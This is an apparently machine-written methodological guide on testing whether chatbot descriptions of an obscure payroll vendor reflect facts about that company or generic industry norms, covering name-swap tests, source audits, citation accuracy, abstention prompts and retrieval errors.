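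## Testing an answer by changing the company's name

In the *name-swap test*, a checker asks a model the same question about Harrow and about other companies, which can include a made-up one, and sees which claims stay the same. The test works because an answer based only on the industry doesn't distinguish one vendor from another.

The test adapts research methods, but it is not an established benchmark, and no one has validated it on claims about companies. One method uses invented names, as Saynova and colleagues did to separate guesses from recall. An older method hides the name. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) had BERT, an early Google model, fill the gap in sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ...", first with the subject and then without it. The two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.6 for more than half of the 41 kinds of fact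 tested. Cao and colleagues also built a test set in which all the possible answers were equally common. On average, the five most common correct answers covered only 7.8% of cases, while the five answers BERT gave most often covered 52%. These numbers don't carry over to chatbots, because BERT could only fill in blanks, but the same comparison can be made with them.

### The procedure

1. Write one question that states the industry and leaves a slot for the company, such as "What can you tell me about [name], a payroll software vendor? Include how it charges, what it connects to, where its head office is and when it started."
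2. Fill the slot in four ways:
   - Harrow Payroll, the company in question
   - Tarnley Payroll, an invented vendor about which the model can have no facts
   - a real peer, meaning a vendor about as little known as Harrow
   - "a typical company" in the industry, which shows what the model treats as usual
3. Ask each version at least ten times, always in a new conversation and with the same model and settings.
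4. Black out the names in the answers, split the answers into atomic claims and group the claims that mean the same thing. With the names hidden, the checker can't favour the expected result.
5. Count how many answers to each version contain each claim. Count refusals and hedged claims separately.

Comparing whole answers would be quicker but much less informative. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested how well 36 models recognised 4,685 people, software projects and other named subjects. They also scored how close each answer was in meaning to a correct description. Answers containing a real, specific fact about the subject averaged 0.88, while those containing none averaged 0.80, and the scores overlapped too much to tell the two groups apart. Two descriptions of payroll vendors would also look alike, even if one included something true only of Harrow.

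### A worked example

The counts in this table are invented. Each is out of ten answers.

| Claim | Harrow | Tarnley (invented) | Real peer | "A typical company" | Log ratio, Harrow to Tarnley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges per employee | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Connects to popular accounting software | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | −0.12 |
| Has its head office in London | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Started in 2011 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

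The last column uses the natural logarithm:

> log ratio = ln(share of Harrow answers with the claim / share of Tarnley answers with the claim)

A log ratio of zero means the claim was equally common for both companies. For per-employee pricing, the log ratio is ln(9/8) = 0.12, so changing the name made almost no difference. The claim also appears in all ten answers about a typical company. These counts suggest that the model's description of Harrow's pricing comes from what is typical of the industry.

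The claim that Harrow's head office is in London, by contrast, has a log ratio of ln(9/1) = 2.20, so it depends heavily on the name. But if the company register gives Harrow's address as Chicago, the claim is false, and the model probably took London from the borough of Harrow.

A low log ratio is evidence of an industry-level claim only if the claim appears often in answers about both companies. A claim that appeared in one of ten answers about each company would also have a log ratio of zero, but it could just be a stray detail.

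### How much ten answers can show

A standard approximation gives the uncertainty in a log ratio. If *a* of *n* Harrow answers and *b* of *m* Tarnley answers contain the claim, then

> standard error = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

and the 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the log ratio. The next table converts the intervals back into plain ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Harrow | Tarnley | Log ratio | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
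|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.78 to 1.63 |
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.94 to 3.46 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2.20 | 9.0 | 1.39 to 58 |
| 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 1.30 to 2.50 |

Ten answers are enough to show that the London claim depends on the name, but not how strongly. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.1% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small counts. Ten answers are too few to settle a case like 9 against 5, but forty are enough. With 9 against 8, the true ratio could still be as high as 1.6, so the name may have some influence.

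The founding year has a count of zero for Tarnley, so its log ratio is undefined. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both counts, which makes the log ratio ln(3.5/0.5) = 1.95. The same adjustment lowers the London claim from 2.20 to 1.85, so a checker who wants to rank claims should apply it to all of them. The founding year then ranks above London despite far weaker evidence, since a split of 3 against 0 would arise by chance about 21% of the time.

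The founding year also shows why the checker's wording of a claim matters. If the model makes up a different year each time, "started in 2011" may by chance appear only for Harrow. The broader claim "gives a specific founding year" might be true of all ten answers about each company, which would show that the model supplies a year for any vendor, real or not.

### What published name swaps have found

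The closest published test concerns people. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave those people the names of 995 public figures. They compared each famous name with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one with a single edit and one invented name. Three current models had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone, and could answer that the text gave too little information.

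Some texts gave no relevant information, such as one that mentioned only that the person had recently joined a choir. On these texts, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often under the famous name than under an invented one. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person. When a text contradicted what the models remembered, no model chose the remembered label.

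Wang and Song treated a difference in answers between names as an error, because the models were supposed to rely on the text. But in a test of claims about a company such as Harrow, a difference means that the name contributed something to the answer, and no difference suggests that the answer reflects the industry.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, swapped brand names instead. They asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions, only one of which came from a real brand. The models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But when they chose between one real and one invented brand, they picked the invented one half the time if its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. As in Wang and Song's study, the name mattered most when the models had little else to base an answer on. Both results suggest that name-swap questions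 should contain no details beyond the industry, because even small ones could outweigh the name.

Two studies of financial text used real companies and removed the name. In one, *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024), seven models rated passages from Japanese earnings reports from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with and without the company's name. The paper reports that roughly 10–20% of ratings changed, but its counts for the six commercial models range from 12% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly all the changes were of one point. Some may be ordinary variation between runs, which is why the name-swap test repeats each version of the question several times.

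*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) replaced the company names in news headlines before GPT-3.5 judged them. In a simulation on past data, trading on the altered headlines earned more than trading on the originals. The paper concludes that the model's general knowledge of the companies had interfered with its assessment of the news. The effect was strongest for large companies.

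These studies show that changing a name can reveal how the name affects a model's answer in tasks involving labels, recommendations and ratings. None of them measured whether models state industry norms as facts about a company.

### Choosing the names

The invented name should reveal as much about the industry as the real one. If Tarnley Systems replaced Harrow Payroll, the model might describe an IT firm, and per-employee pricing would wrongly appear to depend on Harrow's name. Stating the industry in the question helps, but the names should still be equally descriptive. Li and Shi found that a descriptive name can help a model guess. Models were credited with recognising invented people and software projects in at most 2% of answers, but invented research papers in 6%, because models could guess some of the contents from the titles.

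*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) uses replacement names that are absent from a model's training data but look similar to the originals. *MemoReason* (2026) requires invented names to fit their context and rules out near-variants of real historical labels. By the same standard, "Tarnley" would be a poor choice if a well-known vendor were called Tarnly.

A checker also has to make sure that the invented company doesn't exist. Chu and Hou searched the web for each invented brand and screened out any that a model recognised. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *HalluLens* that models often recognise their own inventions as fictional. The team therefore had two models propose names for businesses, events and products, and a third combine them, before running a web search. Even carefully invented names can differ from real ones. Two people rated Jung and Gonen's invented names and found those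 of events, works and places as plausible as rare real ones but less specific.

An invented name may have odd associations of its own, so it is safer to use several. Ten answers about each of three invented vendors are more informative than thirty about one.

Changing only part of the name can help explain a claim that depends on it. If the model also places "Harrow Logistics" in London, the word "Harrow" is probably the cause. Wang and Song's controls with a shared first name or surname work the same way.

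The peer should be about as well known as Harrow, since the model's answer about a famous vendor would include many facts specific to that vendor. Asking the model which company it knows better is an unreliable way to match them. When Li and Shi asked three models to do this for pairs of names, the rankings reflected how widely known each name was across all 36 models, and were almost unrelated to the knowledge the model itself had demonstrated. Comparing the amount of press coverage is a rough alternative.

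### Wording and search

Only the name in the question should change. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this rule in its pairs of questions about real and fictional subjects, swapping one name for another of the same type and leaving the other words unchanged. The version about a typical company also needs small changes in grammar, so its counts are better used as background than as the main comparison.

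Li and Shi tried four wordings of their question, and overall recognition stayed between 50% and 53%. But about one in ten individual results changed between any two wordings, mostly for names that the models only just recognised or only just missed, which could include those of half-familiar companies.

Instructions can matter more than phrasing. When Wang and Song promised a bonus for every specific label, remembered facts replaced missing evidence 12.4 percentage points more often. Adding "be as specific as possible" to the Harrow question might also produce more claims, so that instruction should appear in every version of the question or in none.

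The question should also leave out anything that could identify the real company, such as its address or product names. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at real organisations whose identities it disguises. In an initial probe, at least one model flagged 37 of the 38 candidate changes as familiar. If the Tarnley question mentioned one of Harrow's products, the model might still connect Tarnley with Harrow.

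Replacing the company's name with a code instead of another company's name can itself lower a model's score. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced names in 11 benchmarks with placeholders. The two models with the highest average scores, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini, had the largest drops.

The search setting should be the same for every version of the question. With search off, the test covers only what the model learned in training. With search on, it covers the whole product, which is what a buyer uses, but the results are harder to interpret. A search for Harrow would find its website, while a search for Tarnley might return only buyer's guides or pages about a firm with a similar name. A difference between the answers could then come from those pages rather than from what the model had learned about Harrow. Running the full test once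 with search on and once with it off would help separate these two causes.

### Forrester's questions without the name

Forrester's advice in Search Engine Journal is to leave the company's name out. Asking a model to describe a company by name is "the least informative test available", Forrester argues, because the name itself brings up whatever little material exists. The article instead recommends three kinds of question, illustrated here with Harrow's industry:

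- a question about the category with a qualifier, such as "Which payroll software suits a bakery with 30 staff?"
- a comparison that names only a competitor, such as "What are the alternatives to [Harrow's largest competitor]?"
- a question about a capability, such as "Which payroll systems send figures straight to accounting software?"

These questions test whether the model mentions Harrow and, if so, what it claims. This matters because many buyers will never have heard of Harrow. A model might also wrongly list Harrow among vendors with direct accounting links, which a question about Harrow's pricing would not reveal.

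But if the question doesn't name a company, a checker can't swap the name to see whether a claim depends on the company. An obscure vendor will also rarely appear in the answers. If the model mentioned Harrow in 2% of its answers, a checker would need about 500 answers to get ten that mention it. Forrester gives no data comparing the two approaches. The objection to using the name also matters less here, because any material that Harrow's name brings up should appear as a difference between the answers about Harrow and those about Tarnley.

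Forrester recommends asking repeatedly because the substitutions "move". This is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that a model drifts in the same direction every time, but repetition is useful either way.

### What the test can't settle

A model may refuse to describe Tarnley but answer questions about Harrow. Bang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B treated invented businesses, events and products as real in 2.3% of cases, while Mistral 7B did so in 78.0%. If each answer about Tarnley had an independent 2.3% chance of describing the company, all ten would be refusals about 79% of the time, leaving no description of Tarnley to compare. Both models are old, but current ones may differ as much.

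Refusals can also distort the log ratio. Suppose the model describes Tarnley in only four of ten answers, and all four mention per-employee pricing. Counting refusals as answers without the claim gives ln(9/4) = 0.81, which makes the pricing claim look dependent on Harrow's name. Leaving them out gives ln(0.9/1.0) = −0.11, which suggests the claim comes from the industry. The second figure is closer to what the test is meant to measure, but it rests on four answers that may not be typical. A checker should report both figures and the number of refusals, and rely more on the comparison with the real peer, which the model may refuse to describe less often. The difference in refusals may mean only that "Harrow" is a familiar word, since the known-entity signals inside some models can respond to a name even when the model has no facts about the company.

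The test is also weak when a fact about the company is both well known and common in the industry. Suppose a famous vendor charges per employee, and the model has learned this from thousands of pages about it. The claim might appear in ten of ten answers about the vendor and eight of ten about Tarnley, which gives a log ratio of 0.22. That is the highest possible score when Tarnley's count is eight, and ten answers per company are too few to distinguish it from zero. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked information about the company.

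Claims that contradict the industry norm are much easier to interpret. If the model said in nine of ten answers that Harrow charges a flat fee, but said so only once for Tarnley, the name would clearly be affecting the answer. The counts wouldn't show whether the model had learned the fee from a page about Harrow or confused Harrow with another vendor that charges one.

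## Checking each claim against evidence about the company

The name-swap test shows whether a claim depends on the company's name, but not whether the claim is supported by evidence. To find that out, a checker has to look for evidence about the company itself. The audit below does this for one atomic claim at a time.

1. Rewrite the claim so that it names the company, as in "Harrow Payroll connects to popular accounting software".
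2. Identify the legal entity. Note its registered name, company number, trading names, former names and web address. Keep these beside the claim so that the claim itself doesn't become too specific.
3. Search for the company's name together with the claim. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), a study of statements that companies made before listing their shares, ran this kind of web search and also looked through each company's own filings.
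4. Accept a source only if it names the company, states the property and covers the right date. Copy out the sentence that decides the matter.
5. List sources that describe only the industry in a separate column.
6. Give the claim one of four labels.

| Label | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Supported | An accepted source states the property |
| Contradicted | An accepted source states something incompatible with it |
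| Industry-only | No source about the company settles the claim, but sources about the industry describe the property as usual |
| No source | Neither kind of source |

In the Harrow answer, the claims about pricing, accounting software, set-up time and customers are industry-only. The register contradicts the founding year.

A contradicted claim can still be typical of the industry. If Harrow told its customers on a help page to upload their figures by hand, the claim about accounting software would be contradicted but would still be a category misattribution. The separate column for industry sources keeps such cases identifiable.

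### What counts as a source

Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026), in *Attribute or Abstain*, applied similar rules to real companies. Their benchmark, AfriBizClaims, has 150 queries about businesses in six African countries. An AI judge compared each claim with the page the system cited and had to quote the deciding sentence for every supported claim. A program then checked that the quotation was on the page. The benchmark covers basic facts such as a company's city, sector and website, and has no label for evidence that is only about the industry.

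Its errors show why a source has to meet all the conditions. One answer about "Dana Pharmaceuticals" cited a list that named Dana Drugs Limited. Other answers gave the location of a factory, a shop or a job posting as the company's city. One system treated a notice about website maintenance as evidence of whether the company was operating. In each case the page contained relevant words but did not state the property being checked for the right company.

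Dates cause errors that are harder to see. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small models 1,000 questions about US company filings and required a page number and an exact quotation with each answer. Depending on the model and set-up, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 gave a wrong value but passed every automatic check. With the simplest set-up, 30% of these errors came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 57% had the wrong scale or unit. An answer can therefore include a real quotation about the right company and still make a false claim.

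The wording around a fact matters too. *VERA-8B* (2026), a paper on audit risk, notes that a filing may mention a weakness that exists now, one the company has fixed, or one included only as standard legal text. Similarly, "connects to your accounting software" on an old Harrow page might describe a product the company has withdrawn.

### Ranking the evidence

The table lists sources roughly by how much a false statement would cost whoever made it.

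| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory filings and audited accounts | Revenue, ownership and major lawsuits for a stated period | Most product details; small private firms may file very little |
| Official register | Legal name, registered address, directors and date of incorporation | Whether the business traded before incorporation |
| Signed contract or invoice | What one customer agreed to or paid on one date | What other customers pay |
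| The company's own pages | Advertised prices, features and integrations | Whether the product works as advertised and the page is current |
| Independent reporting | Events that the company may not publicise, such as outages | Anything the reporter copied from a press release |

The ranking of sources depends on the claim. Harrow's price page would be better evidence of its list prices than its accounts would be, and a contract would be better evidence of what a particular customer pays. Trade directories are useful mainly for finding other sources. Gibba and colleagues note that, in the markets they studied, directories disagree with one another, registers are only partly online and many company websites are out of date.

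### Pages that repeat a model's output

Suppose a directory uses a chatbot to write its vendor profiles, and its page on Harrow now lists per-employee pricing. The page names the company, states the pricing and has a recent date, so it appears to pass the audit. But it repeats the error the checker is trying to detect, and another chatbot may later cite the page.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked for AI-written pages among those that four AI search services cited. They submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran an AI-text detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect. It flagged about 16% of them, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. The detector had missed about 31% of articles from sites known for publishing AI-written text, so the real share could be higher.

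AI-written pages can be accurate, and the study did not include questions about companies. For the audit, a checker needs to find out whether the writer had a way to learn the fact. The checker can compare the directory's Harrow profile with its profiles of other vendors. If the profiles all contain the same pricing and set-up claims, the Harrow page is an industry-only source. Five pages that copied one profile count as one source.

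### When there is no source

A claim without a source may still be true, since most companies never publish most facts about themselves. Studies differ on whether to separate such claims from those the evidence contradicts. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US filings, has a single error label for company attributes that contradict the evidence or are absent from it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two.

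Luo and colleagues had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about 30 listed companies, then compared 77,272 claims with the official documents supplied for each memo. The documents contradicted between 1.2% and 1.8% of each system's claims. Another 5.2% to 10.6% were checkable but unresolved, and the researchers did not count them as errors. Counting them would have raised the error rate of one system, Codex, from 1.8% to 7.0%.

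A search can also miss a source that exists. Codex stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. In AfriBizClaims, an AI search agent found confirmed sources for 143 facts about real companies. Pages cited by the systems under test supplied sources for another 55. Relying on the agent alone would have left more than a quarter of these 198 facts without a source.

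It makes sense to ask the company when a decision depends on the claim and a mistake would be worse than the trouble of a phone call. An open question, "How do you charge?", is better than "Do you charge per employee?", which makes a yes more likely. The checker should get the reply in writing and note the date. The reply settles whether the claim is true but doesn't change its label, so it should go in a separate column. Asking about a random selection of industry-only claims would also show how many of them are false, which a search of public sources can't show.

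### Citations in the model's answer

A checker can start with any links the chatbot provides. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A buyer's guide cited for Harrow's pricing would be a real source that doesn't support the claim about Harrow, because it supports only the claim about the category.

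Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often citations fail in this way. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and a search tool, split the resulting reports into sentences and compared each with its cited page. An AI judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are four of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
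|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An industry page cited for a company claim would fall into the gap between the last two columns, but the study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from such citations. When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

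These models are no longer the newest, and the method may overstate the problem. It applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so some failures may involve sentences the citation was not meant to support.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran separate tests on models from the same companies. Only 1% to 2% of links were invented, but the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Other claims had support elsewhere in the answer's citations, or in search results that the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of these pages. A checker should therefore try an answer's other links before deciding that a claim lacks a source.

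Results vary widely between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 58,000 pairs of medical statements and sources in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, and found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

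On AfriBizClaims, by contrast, the cited pages supported about 98% of claims from two simple search systems. Their instructions required them to cite a source for every value and to leave the value blank if there was none. These systems only had to fill in short factual fields from a few retrieved pages, which is easier than writing a report. A third system, built by a company that the paper's first author founded, scored 68%.

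### Can a model do the checking?

Comparing hundreds of claims with their sources is slow, so researchers often give the job to a language model. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors at labelling support as full, partial or none. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that the assessors labelled from scratch. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of these pairs, and the assessors found none in 35%.

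The human labels were also imperfect. Another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original assessors, and sided with GPT-4o more often.

In the following year's test, a different model's scoring was similarly lenient. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS 120B ranked systems in much the same order as human assessors did but gave many of them higher scores. The human assessors gave one system's citations 0.45, while the model gave them 0.68, on a scale where 1 means full support throughout.

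Models can also be too strict. *CiteGuard* (2025) found that models judging citations in scientific writing often rejected correct ones, accepting as few as 16% to 17% of them.

An automatic checker may be good enough to compare two chatbots but not to estimate how often either makes the error. A lenient checker would mark some claims as supported when the evidence is only about the industry, which would lower the measured error rate.

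### Estimating a rate from a sample

Suppose a checker collects 40 answers about different little-known payroll vendors, takes five claims from each and audits all 200. The results are invented:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 98 | 49% |
| Contradicted | 14 | 7% |
| Industry-only | 46 | 23% |
| No source | 42 | 21% |

The industry-only rate is 46 / 200, or 23%. If six of the contradicted claims are also usual in the industry, category misattributions make up 52 / 200, or 26%. The checker should report both figures.

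A different set of answers would give a somewhat different rate. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of claims and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval:

> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For *p* = 0.23 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 18% to 29%. This assumes that the 200 claims are independent, which they probably aren't. If a model has no information about a vendor, several claims in the same answer are likely to be based on information about its industry instead.

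The memos that Luo and colleagues studied show this kind of clustering. Codex made an average of 63.2 claims per memo, and the documents contradicted 1.77% of them. If those errors had been independent, about 68% of memos would have contained at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0177)^63.2). Only 37% did, because the errors were concentrated in fewer memos.

The effective-number correction for judges that share errors also works for claims that share an answer. With five claims per answer,

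> effective number = 200 / (1 + (5 − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the labels within an answer are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than labels from different answers, and 1 if they are always identical.

| ρ | Effective number of claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 18% to 29% |
| 0.2 | 111 | 16% to 32% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 15% to 34% |
| 1 | 40 | 13% to 38% |

The interval can also narrow. If nearly every answer contained one industry-only claim about pricing and four supported claims about other topics, the answers would be more alike than expected by chance, and ρ would be negative.

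The checker can estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing 40 whole answers at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate each time. If the sample includes several answers about each vendor, the checker should draw vendors instead and include all the answers about each one. Gibba and colleagues resampled whole queries in this way. They also averaged their results by query, because long answers can dominate a count of claims. For their weakest system, the share of claims with support was 68% when each query counted equally, but only 39% when each claim did.

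### Having two people label the claims

The interval doesn't cover mistakes in the labels. Two people should label the same random subset to show how consistently people apply the rules. They shouldn't see each other's decisions, any AI judge's labels or the name of the model that wrote the answers. Seeing a label may influence their decisions. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, people agreed with GPT-4o 72% of the time when they could see its label and 56% when they couldn't, although the two groups of questions were different.

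Suppose two people each label 60 of the 200 claims:

| Label | First person | Second person | Both chose it for the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| Contradicted | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Industry-only | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| No source | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 51 |

They agree on 51 / 60 = 85% of claims. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since both often choose "supported". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

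> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Multiplying the two people's shares for each of the four labels and adding the products gives a chance agreement of (30 × 28 + 4 × 4 + 14 × 17 + 12 × 11) / 60² ≈ 0.34. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.77.

Percentage agreement alone can hide a serious problem. In AfriBizClaims, two people working together labelled 102 claims and agreed with the AI judge on 75% of them, but kappa was −0.04, no better than chance. They gave 95% of the claims the same label. In 18 of the 26 disagreements, they marked a claim as supported because the page described the company in the answer, though the question was about a different company. The written rules counted this as an error. When the researchers applied that rule to the human labels, kappa rose to 0.78, but they still reported the human check as a failure.

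For the Harrow audit, the written rules should include the example of a buyer's guide cited for a company claim, and the subset should contain a few test claims with known answers. If kappa is low, the two people should discuss their disagreements, clarify the rules and label a new subset, because agreement on the original claims could come from the discussion rather than the rules.

Kappa measures only how consistently the two people apply the labels if the checker gives them the same pages. If they search separately, it also reflects whether they find the same evidence, which is often the harder part with a company like Harrow.

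## How to reduce the error

The remedy depends on where the fact about the company is when the model answers. A better search can help if Harrow has published its prices and the first search missed the page, but not if Harrow has never published them.

| Where the fact about Harrow is | What could help | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Not public anywhere | Answering "not known", or publishing the fact | Users and developers; Harrow |
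| On a page that the search doesn't return | Matching passages to the company | Builders of search products |
| In the model's input, but the model gives the industry's answer | A stricter instruction | Users and builders |
| In the training text, but overshadowed by the industry's pattern | Contrastive decoding | Developers |

### Asking for two lists

A buyer can't change the model or its search tool, but can ask it to keep category claims and company claims apart:

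> Describe Harrow Payroll in two lists. In the first, put what is usual among payroll software vendors. In the second, put only what a source about Harrow Payroll itself supports, with the source and its date after each item. Cover pricing, accounting software and set-up time. If you find nothing about Harrow on a point, write "not known".

Given the public record on Harrow, a correct second list would contain the products on its website and the 2014 date in the register. Pricing, accounting software and set-up time would all be marked "not known". The first list would still give the buyer the industry's usual pricing, which a refusal to answer would leave out.

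The prompt is free to use, but the buyer has to open the links to check the answer, because a model could still cite a buyer's guide in the second list. Search should be on, since without it the model has no documents to cite.

Gibba and colleagues' results give some support for requiring sources. The systems that had to cite a page or leave a blank made few unsupported claims, though on a simpler task. The buyer should also avoid asking for as much detail as possible, because the models in Wang and Song's study relied on memory more often when pressed to be specific.

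### What "I don't know" costs

Letting a model answer "not known" reduces errors, but it can also remove correct answers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on PopQA, a set of short questions, many about obscure subjects. They let each model answer or decline. When it declined, they made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

The study compared three prompts. The first only asked the question. The second also told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The third, I-CALM, asked for a confidence score, stated the points for each outcome and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate counts per 1,000 questions.

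| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 226 | 64 | 710 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 555 | 444 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 475 | 229 | 296 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 479 | 227 | 294 |

The same instruction can be too weak for one model and far too strong for another. The simple instruction removed most of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, but the model then gave only 46.8% of the answers it could have got right. Gemini kept 83.6% of its right answers, but the instruction removed fewer of its wrong ones. The older Llama 3 8B declined to answer almost every question.

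I-CALM gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, answering earns more on average than declining only if the model is more than 70% likely to be right. Like a moderate penalty for wrong answers, this would discourage guessing Harrow's founding year but not its pricing, where the assumed base rate is 80%. Zong and colleagues also tried a reward of +0.8 for declining, which raises the threshold to 90%.

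Models follow such rules only loosely. In a separate test, raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini decline unless it was almost certain, but the error rate among the answers it gave barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 points cut the rate to 28.5%, but the model still answered some questions, although declining all of them would have earned the most points.

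These results carry over to companies, with one large reservation. PopQA counts a lucky guess as a right answer, so some of the "lost" right answers may have been guesses. Losing those matters little to a buyer as long as the industry's usual practice is still available in a separate list. The study also covered only questions with a single short answer, whereas a description of Harrow contains several claims.

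Other tests confirm that the effect varies between models. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models that each described its subjects correctly in 38.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B declined more often than Gemma 2 9B and gave false descriptions in 30.0% of cases, against Gemma's 58.7%. But GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the benchmark's questions. The paper recommends that models that decline also tell users where to find reliable information, which for Harrow's prices would be its sales team. *CLEAR* (2026) added "I don't know" to the options in medical multiple-choice questions and found that the behaviour of the 17 models tested changed inconsistently, sometimes in ways that made no sense.

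A test can also make a prompt look better than it is. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three older GPT models 100 questions without any supporting text and counted every answer as an error. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered none of them. But a system that refused every question it was ever asked would also have had a perfect score.

### Why a search can return the wrong company

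When a product adds retrieval, its search component often turns the question and each passage into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. This works well for finding a topic but less well for finding a company. A passage on how payroll vendors charge is close in meaning to "How does Harrow charge?" whichever vendor it describes.

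The problem grows with the size of the collection. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) built a collection of 508,714 passages on business risks from the annual reports of 5,210 US companies. Two companies' passages on supply-chain trouble can be nearly identical in meaning. Amin compared similarity search with two other systems, asking 20 questions three times each. Similarity search passed only 3 of 15 attempts at questions that a single document could answer, the type on which it should have done best.

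A second system, which looked up the company's official identification number and then fetched the text filed under it, passed all 15. The third system, which wrote database queries, produced all six of the test's confident false answers, each time by merging different people with the same surname. The second system made no such mistake. Harrow's equivalent identifier would be its number in the company register, which would distinguish it from every other business called Harrow.

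The system with the identification step used 3.6 times as many tokens as the one that wrote database queries, and it did worse on questions that required totals or counts. The test is also small, with one language model and 20 questions written for the purpose.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to label the passages. In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) split 25 annual reports from five large technology companies into 4,490 passages. They attached the company's name, the year, the section and other details to each passage, either as text at the start or as a separate embedding combined with the passage's own. The table shows how often the top five results retrieved with an OpenAI embedding model included a passage that supported the answer.

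| Labels | General questions | In-depth questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Text at the start of the passage | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Separate embedding | 63.3% | 60.0% |

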